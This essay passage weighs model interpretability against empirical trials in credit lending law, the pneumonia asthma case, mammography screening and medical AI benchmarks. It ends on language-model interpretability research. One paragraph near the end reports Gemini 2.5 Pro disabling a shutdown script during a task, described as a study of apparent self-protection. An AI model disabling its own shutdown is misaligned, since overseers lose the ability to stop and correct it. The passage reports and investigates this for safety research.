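The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that lenders have 30 days to send the notice and must either give specific reasons in it or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Even a conversation can trigger this duty. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has refused an application.

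Regulation B requires the notice to state the principal reasons, and citing the lender's internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The CFPB's official interpretation adds that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The CFPB expects a lender that considers only bank references, for example, to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

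The rule doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The interpretation also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant can therefore receive a lawful notice without learning how much each factor mattered or what to do about it.

US law thus requires the bank to give true reasons for the outcome, not to understand the model. But the bank has to know enough about its model to be sure the reasons are true. It can read them from the terms of an additive model. If the model is a black box, the bank needs an explanation that is faithful for that particular applicant, and a surrogate model may not provide one.

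The bureau once said this more directly. According to ABA Banking Journal (2022), CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms couldn't excuse missing reasons by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". A year later, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms when those reasons are inaccurate. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) criticised the later circular for departing from the law and giving the public no say.

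The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault gives the bureau's general grounds, including that guidance shouldn't go beyond the law or burden lenders unnecessarily. The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, and the official interpretation still requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually scored. Lenders that use black-box models therefore have the same duty as before, but the circulars stating that complexity is no excuse are no longer in effect.

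The bureau may have replaced the withdrawn 2022 circular. Liput (2026), in the mortgage trade magazine article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, with much the same message. The article is weak evidence by itself because its description closely matches the 2022 circular, so a lender should confirm with the bureau that the new one exists before relying on it.

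The bureau changed Regulation B in 2026 but left the rules on notices unchanged. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21. The most important here ends the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The others narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes.

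The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Krishnan suggested comparing approval rates between groups to detect discrimination without looking inside the model. Unless the lawsuit succeeds, such comparisons will carry less legal weight under Regulation B, and people who suspect discrimination may then have more need to know what the model uses.

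### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor.

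The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result. A company that thinks the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

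This goes further than the US rule, because a bare phrase such as "length of residence" doesn't explain how the lender used the data. But it doesn't require the customer to understand the whole model, or the lender to use one that people can follow. A bank with a black-box model could run altered copies of an applicant's file and report truthfully which changes would have reversed the decision. The bank would still have to describe the procedure and principles accurately, which is easier with an additive model.

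Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

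Article 86 therefore concerns the decision more than the model. If a loan officer weighs a score alongside other factors, the bank could explain how much weight she gave it and what else she considered. If the score alone determines the decision, it is hard to see how the bank could state the main elements of that decision without knowing what produced the score. Even then, the bank would have to give true reasons, but not a full account of the computation.

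Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal does not change the date for Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter. But it would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, a lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its model.

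### When reasons conflict

All these rules assume that the bank can identify the main reasons for a refusal, but different methods can give different reasons. Even with the exact points from an additive scorecard, the main reasons depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with.

Suppose an applicant loses 40 points for late payments and 30 for debts. Compared with the average applicant, who loses 30 for late payments and 5 for debts, she does worst on debts (25 points behind, against 10 for late payments). Compared with the average approved applicant, who loses 5 for each, she does worst on late payments (35 points behind, against 25 for debts). Both answers are correct according to the scorecard, so a bank should choose one comparison in advance, so that it can't pick whichever reason is more convenient, and tell applicants which one it uses.

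Post hoc explanations of a black box add further disagreements. LIME, for example, alters copies of a file at random, so two runs can list different reasons for the same refusal. Anyone who has the points of an additive scorecard can see why two lists differ, but with a black box it may be impossible to tell whether the lists reflect different comparisons or one of them is wrong.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives an example of two messages a person might receive about her credit score. One says that she is doing well by using little of her available credit, and that lower is better. The other says that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. The messages seem to contradict each other, but both could be true, since she could open more accounts without borrowing more. She can't tell whether that would help her score without knowing how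 it is calculated.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a lender may refuse someone for having "too many accounts open" and accept someone else who has just as many. Additive models have this problem too, although the paper presents it as a weakness of explaining black boxes. Suppose the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 550 on the toy scorecard. An applicant with two late payments and five years in her job scores 530 and is refused. Another with two late payments and 20 years in the job scores 560 and gets a loan. Late payments are a true reason for the refusal, even though they didn't stop the other applicant from getting a loan. The scorecard's advantage is that the bank can show how it added up each applicant's points.

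### What an applicant could change

Recourse is a change a person could make that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. A list of true reasons for the refusal doesn't necessarily identify such a change. If the bank refused everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, Demo 1 would need to bring her total down from 2.99 to zero. Her delinquency subscale adds only 1.97, so a perfect payment record alone wouldn't be enough.

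She would also have to raise the average age of her accounts, which mostly takes time. If the average is 48 months and she opens no new accounts, she will need another 22 months to pass the 69-month threshold. If she has three accounts and opens a fourth, perhaps because someone told her she had too few, the average falls to 36 months. An applicant who saw only the reasons might not realise that opening another account would make things worse.

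Even with a black box, a bank can run altered copies of an applicant's file to find changes that would reverse a refusal, but it still needs to know which changes are realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* points out that the bank would have to ask each applicant how difficult each change would be for them, and that this may be harder to find out than the prediction itself. The bank also has to say how long its advice will hold. If it retrains the model after a year, an applicant who spent 22 months following the old advice may get another refusal.

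Some changes would lower a borrower's predicted risk without making her any less likely to default. Suppose she owes $7,500 on credit cards with a combined limit of $10,000, and so uses 75% of her available credit. If a card company raises her limit by $2,500, that figure falls to 60%. Her predicted risk may fall too, although her debt and income haven't changed.

### Why borrowers default

To prevent defaults, the bank's managers need to know about cases like this. People who use most of their available credit may default because large balances bring large monthly payments. They may also have lost income, which would explain both the borrowing and the default. Or card companies may have noticed that these borrowers were in trouble and cut their credit limits. A model's curve relating credit use to default could look the same in all three cases.

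Monotonic constraints don't solve this problem. They force the model's predicted risk to rise with credit use, but raising a borrower's limit still might not lower her actual risk.

As with the late-payment reminders, an experiment would give the most direct evidence. Suppose the bank has 4,000 struggling borrowers and offers a random half of them lower monthly payments for six months. Of the 2,000 who get the offer, 160 default, compared with 200 of the 2,000 who don't. The difference of 40 is more than twice the standard deviation expected from chance alone, which is about 18, so the offer probably prevented some defaults. The bank can learn this without predicting what any one borrower will do.

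A black-box model could still help by identifying borrowers who are likely to struggle, but the bank couldn't tell from a higher AUC whether the lower payments work.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 10,000 of 14,000 applicants, and 400 of those 10,000 default. It has no such figure for the 4,000 it refused. If 10% of them would have defaulted, the bank turned away 3,600 people who would have repaid, but if 30% would have, it turned away 2,800. The FICO records have the same gap, because they cover late payments from the day an account was opened, and refused applicants never opened one.

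This matters little for forecasting losses as long as the bank keeps approving the same kinds of people, since the forecast covers only loans it has made. It matters much more for refusals, because the bank sees which borrowers default but never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The gap can also distort the model. Suppose the bank used to approve people with five late payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and just 3% of those borrowers defaulted. If the records don't mention guarantors, a model may learn that five late payments are safer than two. A held-out test won't reveal the mistake, because the people with five late payments in the test data had guarantors too.

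An analyst who plots an additive model could see the curve fall where it should rise, and ask why. A monotonic constraint would prevent the fall, but it couldn't show the true risk of people without a guarantor. Here, understanding the model may prevent errors that the bank's usual accuracy tests can't detect.

The bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it made 200 such loans and 40 borrowers defaulted, it would lose $200,000, less the interest the others paid, but it would learn that the default rate in this group was probably between 14% and 26%. Checking how refused applicants fared with other lenders is cheaper, but it covers only those another lender accepted, who may have been safer than the rest.

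## Medical decisions: the pneumonia model and its critics

Hospital records, like the bank's, have a gap. They show how each patient fared with the care they received, but not how the same patient would have fared at home. In the 1990s, this gap had probably given a very accurate pneumonia model a dangerous fault, and a research team had to decide whether to try the model on patients.

### The rule about asthma

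The team wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Looking back on the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues point out that treating low-risk patients at home would save money and be safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

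A neural network was the most accurate model. On one dataset, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

Another program learned a list of rules from the same records. The rules predicted less well than the network, but anyone could read them. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

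Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors said it probably reflected a real pattern in the records. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

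The rule that asthma lowers risk described the past correctly, but a hospital that followed it might send home the patients who most needed to be admitted. The network had learned from the same records, so the team was sure it had picked up the same pattern. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the rule, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

### Why a held-out test can't reveal the error

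Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients with pneumonia, and 1,000 of them have asthma. Doctors sent all 1,000 to intensive care, where 50 (5%) died. If the doctors had sent them home, 200 (20%) would have died.

The hospital trains a model on 8,000 of the records and tests it on the other 2,000, which include 200 patients with asthma. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for each patient with asthma, or 10 deaths in total, and 10 of these patients did die. The hospital therefore starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. Of the next 1,000 patients with asthma, 200 die, rather than the 50 that the model predicted.

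A bigger test set wouldn't have helped, and neither would records from a second hospital that also treats asthmatic patients in intensive care. A model that predicted these patients' true risk at home would predict 40 deaths among the 200 in the test set, four times the number who actually died. Its average squared error for them would be 0.07, compared with 0.0475 for the model that predicts 5%, so an analyst who chose by test score would choose the dangerous model.

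In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma), which is 5% here. The hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20% here, and the records contain no information about that probability.

### What could reveal it

Someone who reads the model can find an error before it harms anyone, as the team did with the rules. But the reader is likely to notice an error only if it conflicts with what they already know. Suppose intensive care had lowered asthmatic patients' risk only to 12%, when the average patient's risk was 10%. The model would then show asthma as slightly dangerous. A doctor might well accept that, although these patients' true risk at home would still be 20%.

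Causal analysis could show how large the error is by comparing asthmatic patients who went to intensive care with similar ones who went home, but in the example no asthmatic patient went home. If doctors had sent home 50 of the 1,000 and 10 had died, the analyst would correctly estimate the risk at 20%, but with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The doctors would probably also have sent home the mildest cases, in which case the other 950 would have been in more danger at home than these figures suggest.

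A randomised trial would settle the question, but it would cause many deaths. If doctors followed the model for a random half of 10,000 patients, about 100 of the 500 asthmatic patients in that half would die, compared with 25 in the other half. A monitoring committee could stop the trial early, but only after deaths had revealed the fault.

A trial can also miss a fault that affects fewer people. With only 50 asthmatic patients in each half, about 10 would die in one half and two or three in the other. Each half would have around 500 deaths in total, and chance alone makes such totals differ by about 30. To find the fault, the researchers would have to suspect asthma beforehand and count the asthmatic patients separately.

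### The faults nobody had found

The team knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment and so looked low-risk in the records. The rule program hadn't produced a rule about pregnancy, but the network was more accurate and might have learned patterns that the rules missed.

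A defender of the network could reply that researchers can test a black box without looking inside it. They could change only the asthma entry in each patient's file and check whether the predicted risk was lower with asthma than without it. With a few dozen features, they could test every feature this way in an afternoon.

That would probably have exposed the asthma problem. But a network can also respond to combinations of features, so a fault might affect only asthmatic patients under 40 with a normal temperature. The later version of the data had 46 features, which form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Each feature can take many values, so researchers who test a network this way can never be sure they have finished.

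The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 has a curve for each of the 46 features and a grid for each of ten pairs of features, so a doctor can see everything that goes into a prediction by looking at 56 pictures. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients from the second dataset and tested it on another 4,352. Of these 14,199 patients, 1,542 had died.

It also had the highest AUC of the models they tried, at 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. These gaps are small for a test set with fewer than 500 deaths, so the order of the models is uncertain. Still, nothing suggests that the team lost accuracy by using a model they could read, and Caruana says the model did as well as the best of the old neural networks.

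### Editing the model

The asthma pattern was easy to find among the pictures. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing that term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The terms are in log odds, so we can work out what each repair would do in the invented example. An average risk of 10% corresponds to a total of −2.20. For a patient who is otherwise average, a model that had learned the 5% figure would add −0.75 for asthma:

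- With the learned term, the total is −2.95 and the predicted risk is 5%.
- With the term removed, the total is −2.20 and the predicted risk is 10%.
- With the term redrawn as +0.81, the total is −1.39 and the predicted risk is 20%.

Removing the term therefore repairs only part of the error. To repair the rest, someone has to supply the figure of +0.81 from doctors' judgement or other studies, because it can't be estimated from the records. The hospital can't check the repair on its held-out records either, because the corrected model will do worse on them than the faulty one.

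Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem. The records also include related information, such as whether each patient was wheezing, and a model with no asthma feature could still learn from it that some patients are safer. He recommends keeping features like asthma, so that the pattern shows up where people expect it, and then editing the model's term for that feature.

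The plots also revealed problems that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before changing the model's terms for these conditions.

The curve for heart rate had an odd shape for a different reason. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who compiled the data entered zero whenever the rate was normal or missing. If a hospital later entered a normal rate of 80, the model would have to predict from a value that was not in its training data.

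These discoveries suggest that the team was right to worry about faults it couldn't see. Caruana believes the old network had also learned the pattern about chest pain, though he offers no test of this. People can miss faults in a readable model too. The team in the 1990s had a logistic regression whose weights anyone could inspect, and still didn't recognise the problem with chest pain.

Faults are harder to find in larger models. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on data from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features for each. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of about 0.78 for both, but it has more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a doctor to check.

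"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" recommends sorting the model's terms by importance. If importance means how much the AUC falls without the term, a dangerous pattern that affects one patient in 200 will rank near the bottom. The paper also suggests measuring the largest effect a term can have on any patient, which would be more likely to bring the pattern to the top. For a single patient, a doctor can also look at the few terms that raised the risk most. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission, mainly because they had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year.

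### London's reply

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that medical models should meet the same standard as drugs, drew a different lesson from the pneumonia case. He accepts that engineers should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because they know most of the causes involved, but doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although it is still unclear why it works.

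London adds that treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the participants who didn't take the supplements.

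In London's view, hospitals should rely on careful tests of whether something works. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who prefers it has to show that patients get something in return. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models without that assurance "a lethal prejudice". Suppose a hospital has 200 beds for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will die without one. If an accurate model gives beds to 80 of those 100 and a simpler one to 70, the hospital needs a very good reason to choose the simpler one. Most jurors in the English citizens' juries preferred accuracy for stroke and kidney decisions, so they would probably agree.

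London also denies that the neural network was wrong about asthma. Given the care that hospitals normally provided, asthmatic patients were less likely to die. A hospital could use such a model to look for patients who need more than the usual care, but not to decide who should go without the usual care, because that is a question about causes, which the network wasn't built to answer. London concludes that people need to know what kind of decision a dataset can support, and should use a model only for decisions on which they have tested it.

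Caruana agrees with much of this. He says the same model could be right for an insurer and wrong for a hospital. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs to predict who will die under the care patients actually get, and correcting the asthma term would make those predictions worse.

London's argument also raises a difficulty for the edited additive model. Every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, so the asthma term is only the most obvious error. If doctors watch very old patients more closely, for example, the model will underestimate their risk at home. Nobody would notice this error in the graph, because the predicted risk would still rise with age. A doctor who has fixed the three or four strange-looking curves might wrongly conclude that the model is now safe for deciding whom to send home.

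Caruana and colleagues similarly warn against reading the curves as causal. Their curve for age jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently. But either jump could be an accident of the data. The curves would also change if someone added or removed other features.

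London is less convincing on how the team could have discovered the problem without reading a model. The team had planned from the start to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, and had doctors to advise them. Yet as Caruana tells it, nobody discussed the asthmatic patients' treatment until the rule appeared. London recommends testing a model on the specific decision it is meant for, but here a full test would have meant sending asthmatic patients home.

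He also suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. It could learn this only if some asthmatic patients hadn't received intensive care. In the invented example they all did, so even more detailed records couldn't have shown the danger.

His examples from the history of medicine also differ slightly from the pneumonia case. The surgeons relied on a false theory of cancer, whereas someone who reads an additive model learns what the model computes, which doesn't require any theory of pneumonia. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were also right. The examples are a good reason to run trials even when a treatment or a model seems to make sense, but they don't show that looking inside the model first is harmful.

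### Accuracy and what doctors do with it

In their 2022 reply, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning black boxes. But they think hospitals can have good reasons to prefer a model that doctors understand, even if it is less accurate. Patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with it, so the most accurate model may not be the best for patients.

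One of their reasons is that doctors may not use a system they can't understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after watching it do well. This is especially common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

Suppose doctors alone would make the right decision for 800 of 1,000 patients, a black box for 900, and an interpretable model for 880. If the doctors follow the black box for half the patients, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and use their own judgement for the rest, they will be right for 850. If they follow the interpretable model for nine patients in ten, they will be right for 872. To do as well with the black box, they would have to follow it for at least 72% of patients.

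Hatherley and colleagues also point out that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. In interviews they describe, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to flag suspicious areas for them to examine. The second group might care more about knowing why the system had flagged an area, since they would be making the diagnosis themselves.

They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice. This is a fair reply to anyone who chooses a model by test scores alone. London instead wants trials that measure whether patients are better off, and the results would include any benefit from doctors understanding the model. In the example above, the interpretable model would do better in a trial comparing the two.

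The argument also depends on doctors following an interpretable model more readily than an opaque one. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula didn't make people follow the model more closely. Doctors may behave differently, but a hospital should check how its own doctors respond before accepting a less accurate model for this reason.

In 2022 Hatherley and colleagues also noted that there was little evidence that even very accurate medical systems benefited patients. Researchers have since completed a large trial in breast screening.

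### A trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readings or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

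The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be aggressive, and a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

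| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a normal result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

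There is stronger evidence that AI saved work and found more cancers at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 may be dangerous cancers that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, and others may be harmless. Researchers will need more time to find out how many there are of each, and whether fewer women die.

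Even so, the trial is much better evidence for using this program than any explanation of its scores would be. It tested whether one radiologist can do the work of two when the program gives a low score, which is the decision hospitals face. The trial took place in ordinary Swedish screening, and the interval cancers showed what screening had missed, so nobody had to know how the program arrived at a score.

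The trial was also safer to run than a pneumonia trial might have been, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. If the program had been unable to detect some kind of cancer, the radiologist might still have seen it.

But even a trial of this size can't rule out the sort of fault that Caruana's team feared. Suppose the program fails for women with a condition that affects one in 200. About 265 women in the AI group would have it, and at the rate found in the trial, only about two of them would have breast cancer. The researchers checked that the program helped across different ages and breast densities, but could only check groups large enough to contain many cancers. As with drugs, hospitals would have to keep watching for failures after they adopted the program. A hospital that later dropped the one remaining radiologist would need a new trial, because this one always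 had a person reading the images.

### Simulated patients

Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients, MAI-DxO, has scored far above general physicians on simulated cases, but it hasn't yet been through a trial like this. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system, and the journal *Science* published a study of it in October 2026. Most medical AI gets all the facts about a patient at once. MAI-DxO instead has to choose what to ask and which tests to order, as The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. It uses a simulated panel of experts to do this, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in.

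The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. A cheaper version that orders tests more sparingly was still right on 81% of the difficult cases.

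These differences are very large, and the cases are more realistic than the multiple-choice questions in earlier studies. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". But the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. In a hospital, a patient with a baffling illness would usually see specialists, and the study didn't compare MAI-DxO with a team of them.

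The difficult cases are also unusual, because journals choose cases that are hard to diagnose. Suppose a serious disease affects one in 1,000 people who come to an emergency department. A system that detects every case but also flags 5% of the other patients would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. We can learn little about the false alarm rate from results on published puzzles. The emergency cases are a better guide, although they too come from records.

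A simulated patient can't forget to mention a symptom, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for a result. Nobody treats the patient afterwards, so the study's scores don't show whether the system would improve patients' health, as EconoTimes points out. A faster diagnosis may save one patient's life but make no difference to another whose treatment would have been the same anyway.

Another study in *Science*, published in April 2026, was closer to clinical practice because it used real hospital records. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed patients from these records better than practising physicians did. But the model worked only from what clinicians had written down, so it relied on them to examine the patient and notice what mattered.

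Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. This will show how well the system assesses real patients. To find out whether it helps them, researchers would also need to let some doctors use its advice and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't use it.

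The pneumonia case is relevant to the Boston researchers because they will test how well the system identifies who in the waiting room needs care first. Treatment doesn't change which disease a patient arrived with, so a benchmark of diagnoses mostly avoids the asthma problem. But if researchers judged urgency by who later became seriously ill, patients whom doctors had treated quickly and well would look as though they could have waited.

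### Which uses call for understanding and which for trials

A hospital or insurer that uses predictions only to plan, without changing anyone's care, needs neither a readable model nor a trial. A hospital that wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die next winter can test the model on last winter's patients. A low predicted risk for asthmatic patients is correct for this purpose, as long as doctors keep sending them to intensive care.

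The decision to use a model should rest mainly on a trial when the model is meant to improve care and researchers can test it without withholding treatment that patients are known to need. Breast screening is a good example, because cancers are common enough for a trial to count and a radiologist still reads each image. The same applies to diagnostic systems such as MAI-DxO if a doctor reviews their advice. An explanation might help developers improve these systems, but patients would benefit much more from evidence that the systems work.

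Understanding a model matters most when it learns from patients whom doctors have already treated and a hospital will use it to make treatment decisions, such as whom to admit, whom to send home early and who needs intensive care. The better the old treatment worked, the safer the sickest patients will look to the model, and no test on old records will reveal the mistake. Someone should therefore examine what the model has learned before any patient depends on it. Models should also be examined this way when a fault could harm a group too small for any trial to study.

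Even for these decisions, a readable model isn't always essential. A hospital could run a pneumonia model for a year without showing doctors its predictions, so that no patient would be sent home because of the model's errors. It could then list every patient the model rated as safe but doctors sent to intensive care. In the invented example, all 1,000 asthmatic patients would be on that list. A doctor reading it would soon notice the asthma, even if the model was a black box.

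This works only for faults that doctors' decisions would expose. If doctors and the model both underestimate the danger to some group of patients, those patients won't appear on the list, and a doctor who reads the model's curves may not notice the error either. After examining the model, the hospital would still need a trial. It could start with patients whom both the doctor and the model consider safe to treat at home, and send a random half of them home. Asthmatic patients would stay out of the trial as long as doctors judged that they needed hospital care.

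## The same dispute in research on large neural networks

A doctor can check the pneumonia model by looking at 56 pictures, but nobody can check a large language model that way. These models have billions of weights, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and are given tasks their developers never thought of. Researchers disagree about why to study how the models reach their outputs. Some want to understand the networks and expect uses to follow. Others mainly want models that behave well, and would study their internals only if that works better than the alternatives.

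### Reverse-engineering a network

Reverse-engineering a network means using its weights and internal activity to work out what procedure it carries out. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), compare this to turning a compiled program, a long list of machine instructions, back into "human-readable source code".

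Suppose a language model can sort a list of numbers. Researchers might find a part of the network that becomes active whenever the model has to compare two numbers, and guess that this part does the comparing. They can test the guess by interfering with that part of the network. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that if the guess is right, they should be able to swap two chosen items in the sorted list without changing anything else the model does.

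The obvious parts to study are neurons, the network's simple units. Each neuron passes on a number called its activation. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image network and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

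Many researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. If h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training makes the approximation close but penalises large values of f, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Researchers then study the few nonzero values. The approximation is never exact, so the autoencoder, like any surrogate, can misrepresent the network.

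### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It reduced their approximation error but couldn't tell how useful a smaller error was. In December 2025 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by proxy tasks instead, which researchers can measure on today's models as stand-ins for what they hope to do with future ones.

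The team had already learned more from one such task than from the error scores. They had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but decided they didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

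The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It used both methods to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that what looked like self-protection was confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without studying any of its neurons.

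They had still learned why the model behaved as it did, so the pragmatic approach doesn't reject understanding but treats it as a means to an end. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes that end as the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The reasoning resembles Krishnan's.

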